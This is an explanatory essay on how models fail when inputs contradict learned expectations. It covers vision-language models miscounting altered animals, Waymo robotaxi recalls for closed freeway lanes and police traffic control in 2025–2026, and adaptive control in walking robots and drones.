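Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one. An extra tail adds image tokens that represent a tail, and these are evidence against the usual answer. When a leg is missing, the tokens in its place represent grass or floor, as they do in most of the picture, and the rest of the animal still looks four-legged.

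Ordinary photographs may also teach models to fill in missing parts. A horse photographed from the side often has one leg hidden behind another, but the correct count is still four. A model that has learned from such pictures would need to tell a hidden leg from an absent one. Nobody has tested this explanation on these images, but it would account for the direction of the difference.

### Changing the question or the picture

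Alzahrani and colleagues then tried five changes that might make the models rely more on the image. All the figures are for altered images with four options.

| Change | Models | Gain in accuracy | Change in usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General name instead of a specific one | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 points | −4.8 points |
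| Reasoning before answering | 4 | 3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| More attention to the edited part | 14 | 3.3 points | −4.0 points |

Replacing "this parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the model makes the error even when the question doesn't name the parrot. It recognises the parrot from the picture. Vo and colleagues likewise found that adding an animal's name to a neutral question changed nothing. With chess pieces, however, naming the game lowered the accuracy of the two models they tested from 27% to 9%. A name can therefore strengthen an expectation when the picture alone has not already done so.

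Blurring also tests this idea, because a model that can't recognise the parrot can't recall how many legs parrots have. The small gain may understate the effect, because the counted parts stayed sharp and a bird's leg is often enough to identify a bird. Vo and colleagues removed much more, for example by cropping animals to the lower half, and average accuracy rose by 21 points. But cropping also makes the legs larger, so reduced recognition may not explain the whole gain.

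The warning is the most revealing of these tests, because it addresses a possible defence of the models. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model's reading of the image is right 99% of the time. When the reading is "five", the chance that the dog really has five legs is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

On this view, "four" is the better answer even though the model read the image correctly, because the model is sensibly taking into account how rare five-legged dogs are. The test is then unfair because half of its images are altered.

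The warning mostly removes that justification. It stated that some images were digitally altered and ended, "Count only what you actually see." If "some" means one image in ten, the same calculation gives a 92% chance that the dog has five legs, so a model that reads the image reliably should change nearly all of its answers. But mean accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Either the models' readings are much less than 99% reliable, or the models don't combine them with the expectation in anything like this way.

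### Where the evidence goes missing

Vo and colleagues tested whether the count reaches the language model in LLaVA-OneVision-S. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the numbers inside the model. The probe was right 95% of the time on the vision encoder's output, 91% after the connecting network, and 89% in the language model's last layer. The complete model scored 50%, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

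Information that separates the two groups therefore survives almost to the end of the model, but the model doesn't use it to answer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected. That conclusion needs some caution, because the probe learned from about 5,600 generated pictures and may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the extra leg. The language model is also tiny and scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar subject, so some of its trouble is with counting itself.

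Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the position that produces the answer gave to the edited part. This attention was 35% higher in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% higher in Gemma-3-4B when the answer was right than when it was wrong. The extra attention may cause the right answers or merely accompany them, since a large, clear edit might both draw more attention and be easier to count.

They therefore changed the attention directly. Each layer has several separate sets of attention weights, called heads. Within a head, the weight on token j depends on a score z:

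weight on j = exp(zⱼ) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Adding log α to a token's score z multiplies exp(z) by α. If the edited part receives 2% of a head's attention, α = 3 raises its share to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.98), or 5.8%. The researchers made this change in the 5–10% of heads that already attended most to the marked region, and in some versions also hid the rest of the image from those heads.

All 14 open models improved, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. Because the intervention changed only the weights of the image tokens, this supports the claim that those tokens already contained at least some of the evidence needed for the right answer.

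The average gain of 3.3 points does not show that too little attention is the main cause of the errors. It is small beside the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images. It is also an upper bound for the 12 settings the researchers tried on each model, because they reported the best one, which would produce some apparent gain by luck alone. The method also relied on boxes that people had drawn around the edited parts to direct the model's attention. Attention to the right place is not always enough. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given an Audi logo with five rings, put strong attention on all five and answered "4".

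### Worked examples in the prompt

Putting solved examples before the question produced larger gains. Wang and colleagues gave models up to 32 other images with the correct answers, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5", without changing the models' weights. Their test covers counting, colour, shape, direction and position. The sets of examples mixed ordinary and altered images.

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered images but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. This suggests that the model could already do much of the task and that the examples made it rely less on recall. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both kinds of image, and a few examples are unlikely to teach a model to count.

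In the counting task, accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered images but fell by 6.3 points on ordinary ones. The examples may have worked partly by making unusual counts a more likely answer, whatever the image contained.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the cause more directly by blocking the image tokens whose content suggested the subject, such as "peacock", while the model answered with no examples in the prompt. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in the counting task rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of other image tokens at random helped less. Recognising the subject therefore contributes to the errors, at least in the two models they tested this way.

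The examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. They also didn't consistently improve counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes. Examples can help a model use an ability that an expectation was masking, but they don't reliably improve a weak ability.

Vo and colleagues gave other models two labeled examples, one of an ordinary animal and one of an animal with five legs. With these examples, GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. In some answers, o4-mini described the labels as mistaken.

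### Longer reasoning and image tools

Alzahrani and colleagues measured their 3.8-point gain from reasoning in one run of four open models, each allowed up to 16,384 tokens. Vo and colleagues found that the accuracy of reasoning models rose to about 40% as their reasoning got longer, then fell. This is only a correlation, since harder images may lead to longer reasoning. Reasoning seems to help most when the picture has a clear structure. GPT-5 scored 84.7% on the altered chess and xiangqi positions but 4.8% on the altered animals.

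Tools that crop and enlarge an image produced similar results. With access to them, o4-mini scored 25.1% on the whole benchmark, compared with 23.2% without. It used them on only 30% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions averaged 52%, but was only 8% for animals, so using the tools more often might not have fixed its errors in counting legs.

Models trained to point at objects were much better at counting legs. Molmo-72B can output the coordinates of each object before giving a total. Its accuracy on altered animals was 49% overall and 90% when it pointed. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model, scored 74% in a mode that outputs only coordinates, which the researchers then counted. Having to place a point for each leg makes a model rely less on recalling how many legs the animal usually has.

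Telling a general model to work this way does not replace that training. When Vo and colleagues instructed their five main models to locate each leg before counting, accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Even with pointing, Moondream-2B got 17% of the altered logos right and none of the invented grids.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 do better on Vo and colleagues' benchmark but still do poorly on new tests. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on the benchmark, with counting and yes-or-no questions combined. The five models from 2025 had averaged 17% on the counting questions and 25% on the yes-or-no questions. Some of the improvement may come from the benchmark appearing in training data, because it had been public for over a year.

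Lan and colleagues then made 100 new pictures of objects with unusual numbers of parts, such as a chair with five legs. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 14% and 26%. The researchers kept only pictures that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong at first, so these scores exaggerate how often models fail on altered images in general. But the selection can't fully explain the low scores, because the other five models weren't used to choose the pictures and did no better than Gemini.

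A common worry about this research is that models may be reacting to flaws in generated images. CounterCount's pictures are all synthetic, because it is very hard to find two real photographs that differ only in the number of legs. In the same study, Lan and colleagues also edited 20 real photographs in the same way as their generated pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 6 of them (30%), compared with 26% of the generated pictures. Twenty photographs are too few for a precise comparison, and the altered parts were still artificial, but the results give no sign that real photographs make the task easy.

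Both 2026 tests measured quick answers. Lan and colleagues asked for the count alone and cut answers off after a few tokens. CounterCount tested only two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both with reasoning switched off. The scores therefore don't measure how often the strongest models of late 2026 would still answer "four" under the conditions most likely to help, which are long reasoning and tools to enlarge the image and mark each leg.

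## Robotaxis in closed lanes and at junctions directed by police

Road crews and police officers can override a road's usual rules while barely changing how it looks. A closed lane has the same surface and markings as an open one, and a traffic light can stay green while an officer holds traffic back. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trouble with both situations in 2026. Unlike the cars in the fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018, its taxis have nobody in the driver's seat to correct them.

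### How the taxis drive

Waymo's fifth-generation car, a converted Jaguar, has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars; the newer sixth generation has fewer sensors. The software compares sensor data with a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights that Waymo makes in advance. Learned models identify objects and predict how other road users will move, and planning software chooses a path and a speed. The map is generally accurate for the permanent road, but it can be wrong about a lane that a crew closed an hour ago.

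When the software is uncertain, the car can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. Waymo says these workers don't steer the car.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. By then, the cars had carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, and Waymo had tested them over millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, so the software had almost certainly encountered traffic cones many times.

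### School buses, dark signals and floods

Waymo's first recall in this period concerned school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a report that manufacturers must file with NHTSA when they recall a vehicle. The cars had long had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

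The cars therefore responded correctly to the bus at first, but then the goal of keeping out of the way overrode the reason for stopping. Making room is right when an ordinary city bus is trying to pull out, but the flashing lights showed that this case was different. The filing identifies the change in prediction as the trigger, but does not say whether a learned model or a hand-written rule set the priorities.

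Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this fault. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. The violations after the update may have had other causes, since the filing counted only the citations that Waymo attributed to this fault.

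During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and stood still for too long. The power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software already correctly treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and later announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively.

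A queue of this kind grows quickly. If 50 workers each need 30 seconds per question, they can answer 100 questions a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 50 a minute, and after ten minutes a car that sends a new question waits five minutes for an answer. Remote help works well when cars run into difficulty at different times, but a power cut leaves hundreds of them needing help at once.

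On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As with the buses, the failure came after detection, since slowing down is a sensible response to a wet road but not to one that a car can't cross.

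### Thirteen cars in freeway roadworks

The closed-lane incidents began that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix. In each, a car drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

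On 18 May, seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that separated the closed lanes from the adjacent ones. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* gives a passenger's account of one such ride in May. The car first tried to merge into other lanes on Highway 101. It then drove through the cones and sped up, despite the signs and lights. A highway patrol car followed, and an officer shouted at the taxi to stop.

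The filing attributes the incidents to the software failing to recognise the roadworks, "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, or both. These are different faults, and it is unclear from the filing how many of the 13 incidents each one explains. According to the filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp signs. It gives both possibilities for the Bay Area cars. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, suggested that the cars were using closed road to get around queues. That fits the passenger's account of the failed merges, but the filing doesn't identify the other hazards.

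The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the fifth-generation system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every vehicle by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognising roadworks, gave roadworks a higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to give remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

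### October and November 2026

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company released another update on 6 November, intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

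KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places those three cars on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The day after they entered the closure, another Waymo car tried to pass a police *traffic break*. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before the police blocked its way.

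California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous cars on the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department called driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. It told KQED that the restriction would last until Waymo showed effective corrective action. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that on the following Wednesday, 18 November, Waymo decided to stop using freeways in the rest of the country.

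On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive in them, and the other for failing to stay stopped when a police officer or other emergency worker is directing traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for that fault on 6 November.

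| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Incidents reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | moving off before a school bus had finished its stop | 3,067 | 12 citations | software update |
| May 2026 | slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | 3,791 | 1 | no driving where and when floods are likely, until a final fix |
| June 2026 | entering freeway roadworks | 3,871 | 13 | software update, more remote help |
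| November 2026 | entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | no freeway driving, until a final fix |
| November 2026 | not staying stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | a collision | software update |

Reports disagree on how many vehicles each November recall covered. Rivers gives 4,488 and Wilkins gives more than 4,400, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. The June filing has the same number, so that report probably repeated the old figure. The larger number is also more plausible because the November recalls include sixth-generation cars and the fleet had grown.

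### Cones and raised hands as contradicting inputs

In nearly all driving, a car may use a clear lane with ordinary markings, but a few cones can close that lane. A closed lane is therefore a good candidate for a familiar-looking input that contradicts a model's training, and human drivers can see the contradiction from the cones and signs. Another candidate is a ramp that looks normal apart from a closure sign. During a traffic break, the slow vehicle ahead is a patrol car with its lights on, so a car should stay behind it rather than overtake as it usually would.

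Neither Waymo nor a regulator has said that a learned expectation caused these incidents, so this explanation is an interpretation. It is plausible if the software failed to recognise the roadworks, because a model trained mostly on open lanes could give too little weight to a few small objects at the edge. If the software recognised the roadworks but gave priority to something else, the fault lay in how it weighed one danger against another, and training it on more pictures of cones would not have fixed that.

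A short calculation shows how a car could detect a closure fairly well and still drive into it. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that a lane is closed. Entering a closed lane does harm C on average, and staying out of an open one, perhaps by braking in fast traffic, does harm S. The car should stay out if

p × C > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (C + S)

If entering a closed lane is nine times as harmful as staying out of an open one, the car should stay out whenever p, the probability that the lane is closed, is above 10%. If the software treats the two harms as equal, the car stays out only when p is above 50%. With the same cameras and recognition model, a car that estimates p at 30% would stay out under the first setting and drive in under the second. The numbers are invented, but "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards describes an error of this general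 kind.

Setting the threshold very low also causes problems, because a car that stops for every doubtful cone will block many roads, and a stationary car on a freeway is dangerous. In May 2021, a Waymo minivan in Chandler, Arizona, came to cones blocking a lane and got stuck. When a support crew arrived, the minivan started to drive away and then stopped across a three-lane road (Hawkins, 2021, *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic*).

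A robotaxi can lose sight of a police officer whose hand signals still apply. While the officer is in view, the raised hand shows that the traffic light no longer determines who may go. If a lorry then passes between the officer and the car, the cameras may show only a junction and a green light, as they would on a normal day. The contradiction would be hidden from a model that used only the latest images, but a record of the last few seconds would still contain the evidence. Whether the contradiction is visible therefore depends on how much of the past the engineers include in the input. The Uber software at Tempe similarly lost evidence when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

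The brief public description of the hand-signal collision omits the colour of the light, what blocked the view, and whether the software no longer had a record of the officer or had stored the instruction but wrongly treated it as finished. Software that stores an officer's instruction also needs a rule for when to discard it, because a car that waited for a new signal from an officer who had left would never move.

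Hogan's broader point about the traffic break is that police improvise. An officer can impose a temporary speed limit and traffic pattern that no sign announces. When first encountering a traffic break, Hogan was confused and didn't know its name or purpose, but still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Waymo can now train its software on traffic breaks, but it can't collect examples of every instruction an officer might invent.

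### Why the June update did not prevent the autumn incidents

Wilkins and Rivers both describe the November filing on closed lanes, but neither reports why the June update fell short. According to the filing, the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The June update was supposed to improve recognition, among other things, so that part of the remedy was evidently incomplete.

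The wording of the June filing suggests some reasons. Two of the changes, slowing down and responding better to emergency vehicles, apply only after the software has detected a possible construction zone, so neither helps if detection fails. The improved response to emergency vehicles also might not apply during a traffic break, which can take place where there are no roadworks.

Waymo also broadened its description of the fault, from entering *construction zones* in June to entering *closed lanes* in November. Crews and police close lanes for crashes, debris and other emergencies as well as for construction, and the operational changes made in June to identify planned closures could not cover lanes closed without notice. It is unclear from the reports how many of the autumn closures were unplanned.

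The June recall covered only the fifth generation, whereas the autumn incidents involved both generations. This difference in cars can't be the main explanation, because the fifth-generation cars had received the June software.

Waymo had by then made three rounds of changes, in April, June and early November, and more incidents followed each of them. After the June recall, Koopman had already complained in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that this was the third problem on which the company's quick fixes had failed. The criticism has held up well, but the fixes may still have had some effect. The April changes were made after cars missed signs at ramps in Phoenix, while the cars that failed in May drove between cones in California. The reports also mention no closed-lane incidents between late June and the start of October. Each update may have dealt with the closures it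 was built for but not others, much as KataGo learned to handle one kind of ring and lost to the next. These filings don't give the number of closures that the cars passed safely, so they can't show whether the rate of incidents fell.

### Updates, remote help and a smaller operating domain

Waymo owns its taxis, so it can update the whole fleet in days, without the garage visits that carmakers' repairs used to require. But a single release can also introduce a fault into every taxi, as happened with the school-bus fault. The feature that caused it had worked well until another component changed.

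When a closure is planned in advance, mapping it is easier than improving the software's perception. If the road authority publishes the closure and Waymo adds it to its maps, the software no longer has to infer it from cones. This is like recording the switch in the example of the line fitted to a curve, and specifying what to do when it is on. But crews start late, finish early and move their cones, so the published schedule will sometimes be wrong.

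Remote help comes too late to prevent most freeway incidents. A person who looks at the images, understands the scene and answers within ten seconds has been quick, but at 65 mph a car travels about 290 metres in that time. The June filing therefore describes remote assistance for a car that has already entered a construction zone. A remote worker can help the car leave safely, which matters to the people working there, but only after somebody or something notices that it is in the wrong place.

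The most dependable remedy is to narrow the operating domain, which works even if nobody understands why the software fails. Waymo did this for floods on the day of the incident, by changing its maps and adding weather-related controls, and again in November, by leaving the freeways. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the company removes the troublesome inputs from the conditions in which the model is used instead of trying to reduce the model's error on them.

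How well this works depends on how clearly a company can draw the boundary. Freeways are easy to exclude because they appear on the map and do not move, although a police detour could still direct a taxi onto one, as Hogan points out. Flooded roads are harder, since the controls rely on predicting where water will collect, and a restriction wide enough to be safe will also keep cars off many dry roads. Junctions directed by police are almost impossible to exclude, because police can take over any junction at any time and a company could avoid them only by not driving in cities.

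The restriction also lengthens passengers' trips. Using freeways had cut some Bay Area journey times by as much as half, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. And the restriction doesn't address closed lanes on ordinary streets, where speeds are lower but pedestrians are closer.

### What the crash record says about these faults

Waymo's strongest defence is that its cars crash much less often than people do. Rivers cites Waymo's claim, from September 2026, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

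Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, explained the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They divided crashes by miles driven without a human at the wheel, then did the same for human drivers in the same areas, using police crash records and mileage estimates. They adjusted the human figures for where in each city the taxis drove and for injury crashes not reported to the police. Over 56.7 million miles, the taxis had about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

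The approach is sound in important respects, because serious injuries are hard to overlook and companies must report crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the number of crashes. The human benchmark is easier to dispute, because it depends on estimates and includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re took part in a separate comparison based on liability claims, which partly avoids the problem of unreported crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, and the advantage remained large against recent car models with modern safety features. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it was not fully independent.

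These results are good evidence that the taxis are safer on average on the streets where they mostly drive. They are much weaker evidence about freeways, because the 2025 comparison covered ordinary streets, and almost none about rare situations. If a fleet encountered few closed lanes, it could enter every one of them and still have an excellent average safety record.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury, and the NTSB also opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If Waymo is right, the software did better than that driver would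 have, although a careful driver might also have been going more slowly outside a school.

None of the 24 closed-lane incidents in the two recalls led to a collision or an injury. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports this for the 13 in spring, and Claims Journal cites Waymo for the 11 in autumn. The cars could still detect people and obstacles while in the wrong lane. Hogan, who supports the freeway pause, doubts that the car at the traffic break would have done much harm.

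Twenty-four incidents is a small sample, however. If one such incident in ten ended in a collision, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing none in 24, assuming the incidents were independent. They weren't, because 15 of them happened on three days. Every car runs much the same software, so if one taxi misinterprets a closure, the next is likely to do the same. The 24 incidents fell on at most 12 days. If one such day in ten produced a collision, the chance of 12 days without one would be 28%.

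A fair comparison with human drivers would also need the rate at which they enter closed lanes, but police crash records include only the cases that end in a crash. Waymo's safety board made a similar comparison for school buses, looking at how often people pass them illegally before it decided on the recall. The California regulator acted on closed lanes without such a figure and before any collision with a road worker.

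## Drones and walking robots when the change does not show in the input

The cones around a closed lane appear in the camera image, but a gust of wind, a heavy load or a film of oil on the floor can change what a robot should do while its current sensor readings stay ordinary. A policy that responds only to the current readings can't handle these hidden contradictions, however well engineers train it.

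### One reading, two right actions

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, named the underlying problem *perceptual aliasing*, which occurs when different situations produce the same internal reading in the robot. The harm is clearest when those situations need different actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forward but should back up only if a battery charger is behind it.

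Suppose a robot with a weakened motor has to swing a joint from 0° to 10°, and it returns the joint to 0° before each attempt. The policy's only input is the joint's starting angle, which is always 0°.

| Command | Healthy motor | Motor at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10° | 5° |
| 15 | 15° | 7.5° |
| 20 | 20° | 10° |

Let p be the probability that the policy sends 10, and q the probability that it sends 20. The reading is the same whether the motor is healthy or weak, so neither probability depends on the motor's state, and p + q can't exceed 1. The policy is right with probability p when the motor is healthy and q when it is weak, so if it is always right in one condition, it is always wrong in the other.

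If both conditions are equally common, the policy succeeds in (p + q)/2 of its attempts, which is at most 50%. If the motor is weak in one case out of ten, the best policy always sends 10, which succeeds 90% of the time but fails whenever the motor is weak. Training can produce an even worse policy. With equally common conditions and a squared-error loss, the policy would learn to send 15, which is wrong for both motors. The argument covers every possible rule from readings to commands, so neither a larger network nor more examples would help.

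A record of the last attempt can reveal a weak motor when the current input does not. If a command of 10 moved the joint by only 5°, the motor is weak. A policy with memory has to guess on the first attempt but can then be right every time, as long as the motor doesn't change again. Over 100 attempts, it averages half an error, compared with at least 50 errors for a policy without memory.

Aliasing can cause trouble even when the right action is the same in both situations. Whitehead and Ballard described a task with seven positions in a row, numbered here from 0 to 6, and a reward just beyond the last. The right action is always to step forward. The learner estimates each position's value, which is the reward it can expect from there, reduced by, say, 10% for each further step.

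Now suppose positions 2 and 5 produce the same reading, so the learner has only one value, V, for both. Position 4 is one step before position 5, so its value is 0.9V. From position 3, a step forward leads to position 4, with a value of 0.9V, and a step back leads to position 2, with a value of V, so the learner turns back. Whitehead and Ballard found that the learner abandoned the best policy even when it started with that policy, and never settled on another.

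One remedy was to let the robot choose where to look and learn which observations distinguish the situations that matter. This worked for a restricted class of tasks in which actions have predictable effects. But no camera angle shows the strength of a motor, so a robot has to infer such conditions from how its body moves.

### A walking robot that estimates hidden conditions

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did this in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) with the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. They used no camera. The current reading consisted of 30 numbers: the positions and speeds of 12 joints, the body's tilt in two directions, and whether each foot was touching the ground. None of these numbers gives the friction of the floor or the weight on the robot's back.

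The researchers trained everything in simulation, where the software sets the hidden conditions and can supply them. In the first phase, a small network took 17 numbers describing the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground, and compressed them into eight extra inputs for the walking policy. Reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) trained the network and the policy together, so the eight numbers didn't have to correspond to any physical quantity, as long as they helped the robot walk.

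A real robot can't measure those 17 conditions directly. In the second phase, the researchers trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of readings and commands. The simulator supplied the correct values for training. The module can make this estimate because load, friction and motor strength affect how much a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one, as in the example of the weakened motor.

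During this phase, the simulated robot walked using the module's own estimates, including its poor early ones. As with DAgger, the training data therefore included stumbles as well as smooth walking.

On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second. It takes the current reading, its previous command and the latest eight numbers, and outputs a target angle for each joint. The adaptation module updates the eight numbers about ten times a second. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

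The table gives success rates in simulated tests, where the hidden conditions covered slightly wider ranges than in training and changed about once a second on average.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Trained to cope without information about the conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical conditions directly | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% |

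Removing the module lowered performance by 21 points, but that comparison overstates RMA's advantage because its walking policy had learned to depend on the eight numbers. The policy trained to walk without them is a fairer baseline. RMA beat it by 11 points, about 80% of the gain possible from knowing the true conditions.

Estimating the physical conditions directly worked poorly. One likely reason is that different conditions can have the same effect. A heavier load and weaker motors might both make the legs sag, and half a second of movement may not be enough to tell them apart. RMA can work without telling them apart if the right response to both is the same.

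Kumar and colleagues covered the real robot's feet in plastic and had it cross a plastic sheet covered in oil. It succeeded in 90% of runs. In the run they analysed, two of the eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the robot was on the oil. The robot returned to roughly its earlier stepping rhythm, with slightly higher knee torque.

The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, although training had covered only loads up to 6 kg. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell with loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward. These indoor tests had at most five trials per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

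### A drone that adjusts 12 coefficients in flight

For a drone, wind is the main hidden condition. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split its effect into a part that training can fix in advance and a part that has to change during the flight:

force of the air ≈ φ(x) × a

Here x describes the drone's motion, including its speed and tilt. A neural network computes φ(x), a set of basic force patterns that are the same in every wind. The 12 coefficients in a determine how much each pattern contributes in the current wind.

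The team trained the network on 12 minutes of flight, two in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. Because a drone leans into the wind, the network could have identified the wind from the drone's tilt and built the wind's effect into φ, leaving too little for the coefficients to adjust. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to identify the wind from φ and penalised the first network when the second succeeded.

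In flight, the software repeats four steps, about 50 times a second:

1. It computes φ from the drone's current motion.
2. It multiplies φ by the current coefficients to predict the force of the air, and adjusts the thrust to cancel that force.
3. It uses the drone's acceleration to estimate y, the force that the air actually exerted.
4. It updates the coefficients.

The update rule is

rate of change of a = −λa − PφᵀR⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀs

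The first term pulls the coefficients gently towards zero, which helps keep the system stable. The middle term corrects the prediction error, φa − y. The last term responds to s, which measures how far the drone is off its planned course and how fast it is moving away from it. P controls the size of the corrections, and it grows when the coefficients are uncertain and shrinks as measurements come in. R represents the expected noise, so noisier measurements cause smaller corrections.

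As a simplified example of how long this takes, suppose there is a single coefficient, φ is 1, and each update removes 20% of the prediction error. If a steady wind begins to push with 4 newtons of force, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.8 newtons after one update, 1.44 after two, and 3.57 after ten, which take a fifth of a second. While the estimate is too low, the thrust cancels only part of the wind's force, and the drone drifts.

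O'Connell and colleagues tested the drone on a figure-of-eight course in a wind tunnel with 1,296 fans. The table gives the drone's average distance from its planned position, in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | 10.8 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI, an established adaptive method | 6.3 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
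| Neural-Fly's updates without learned patterns | 5.0 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

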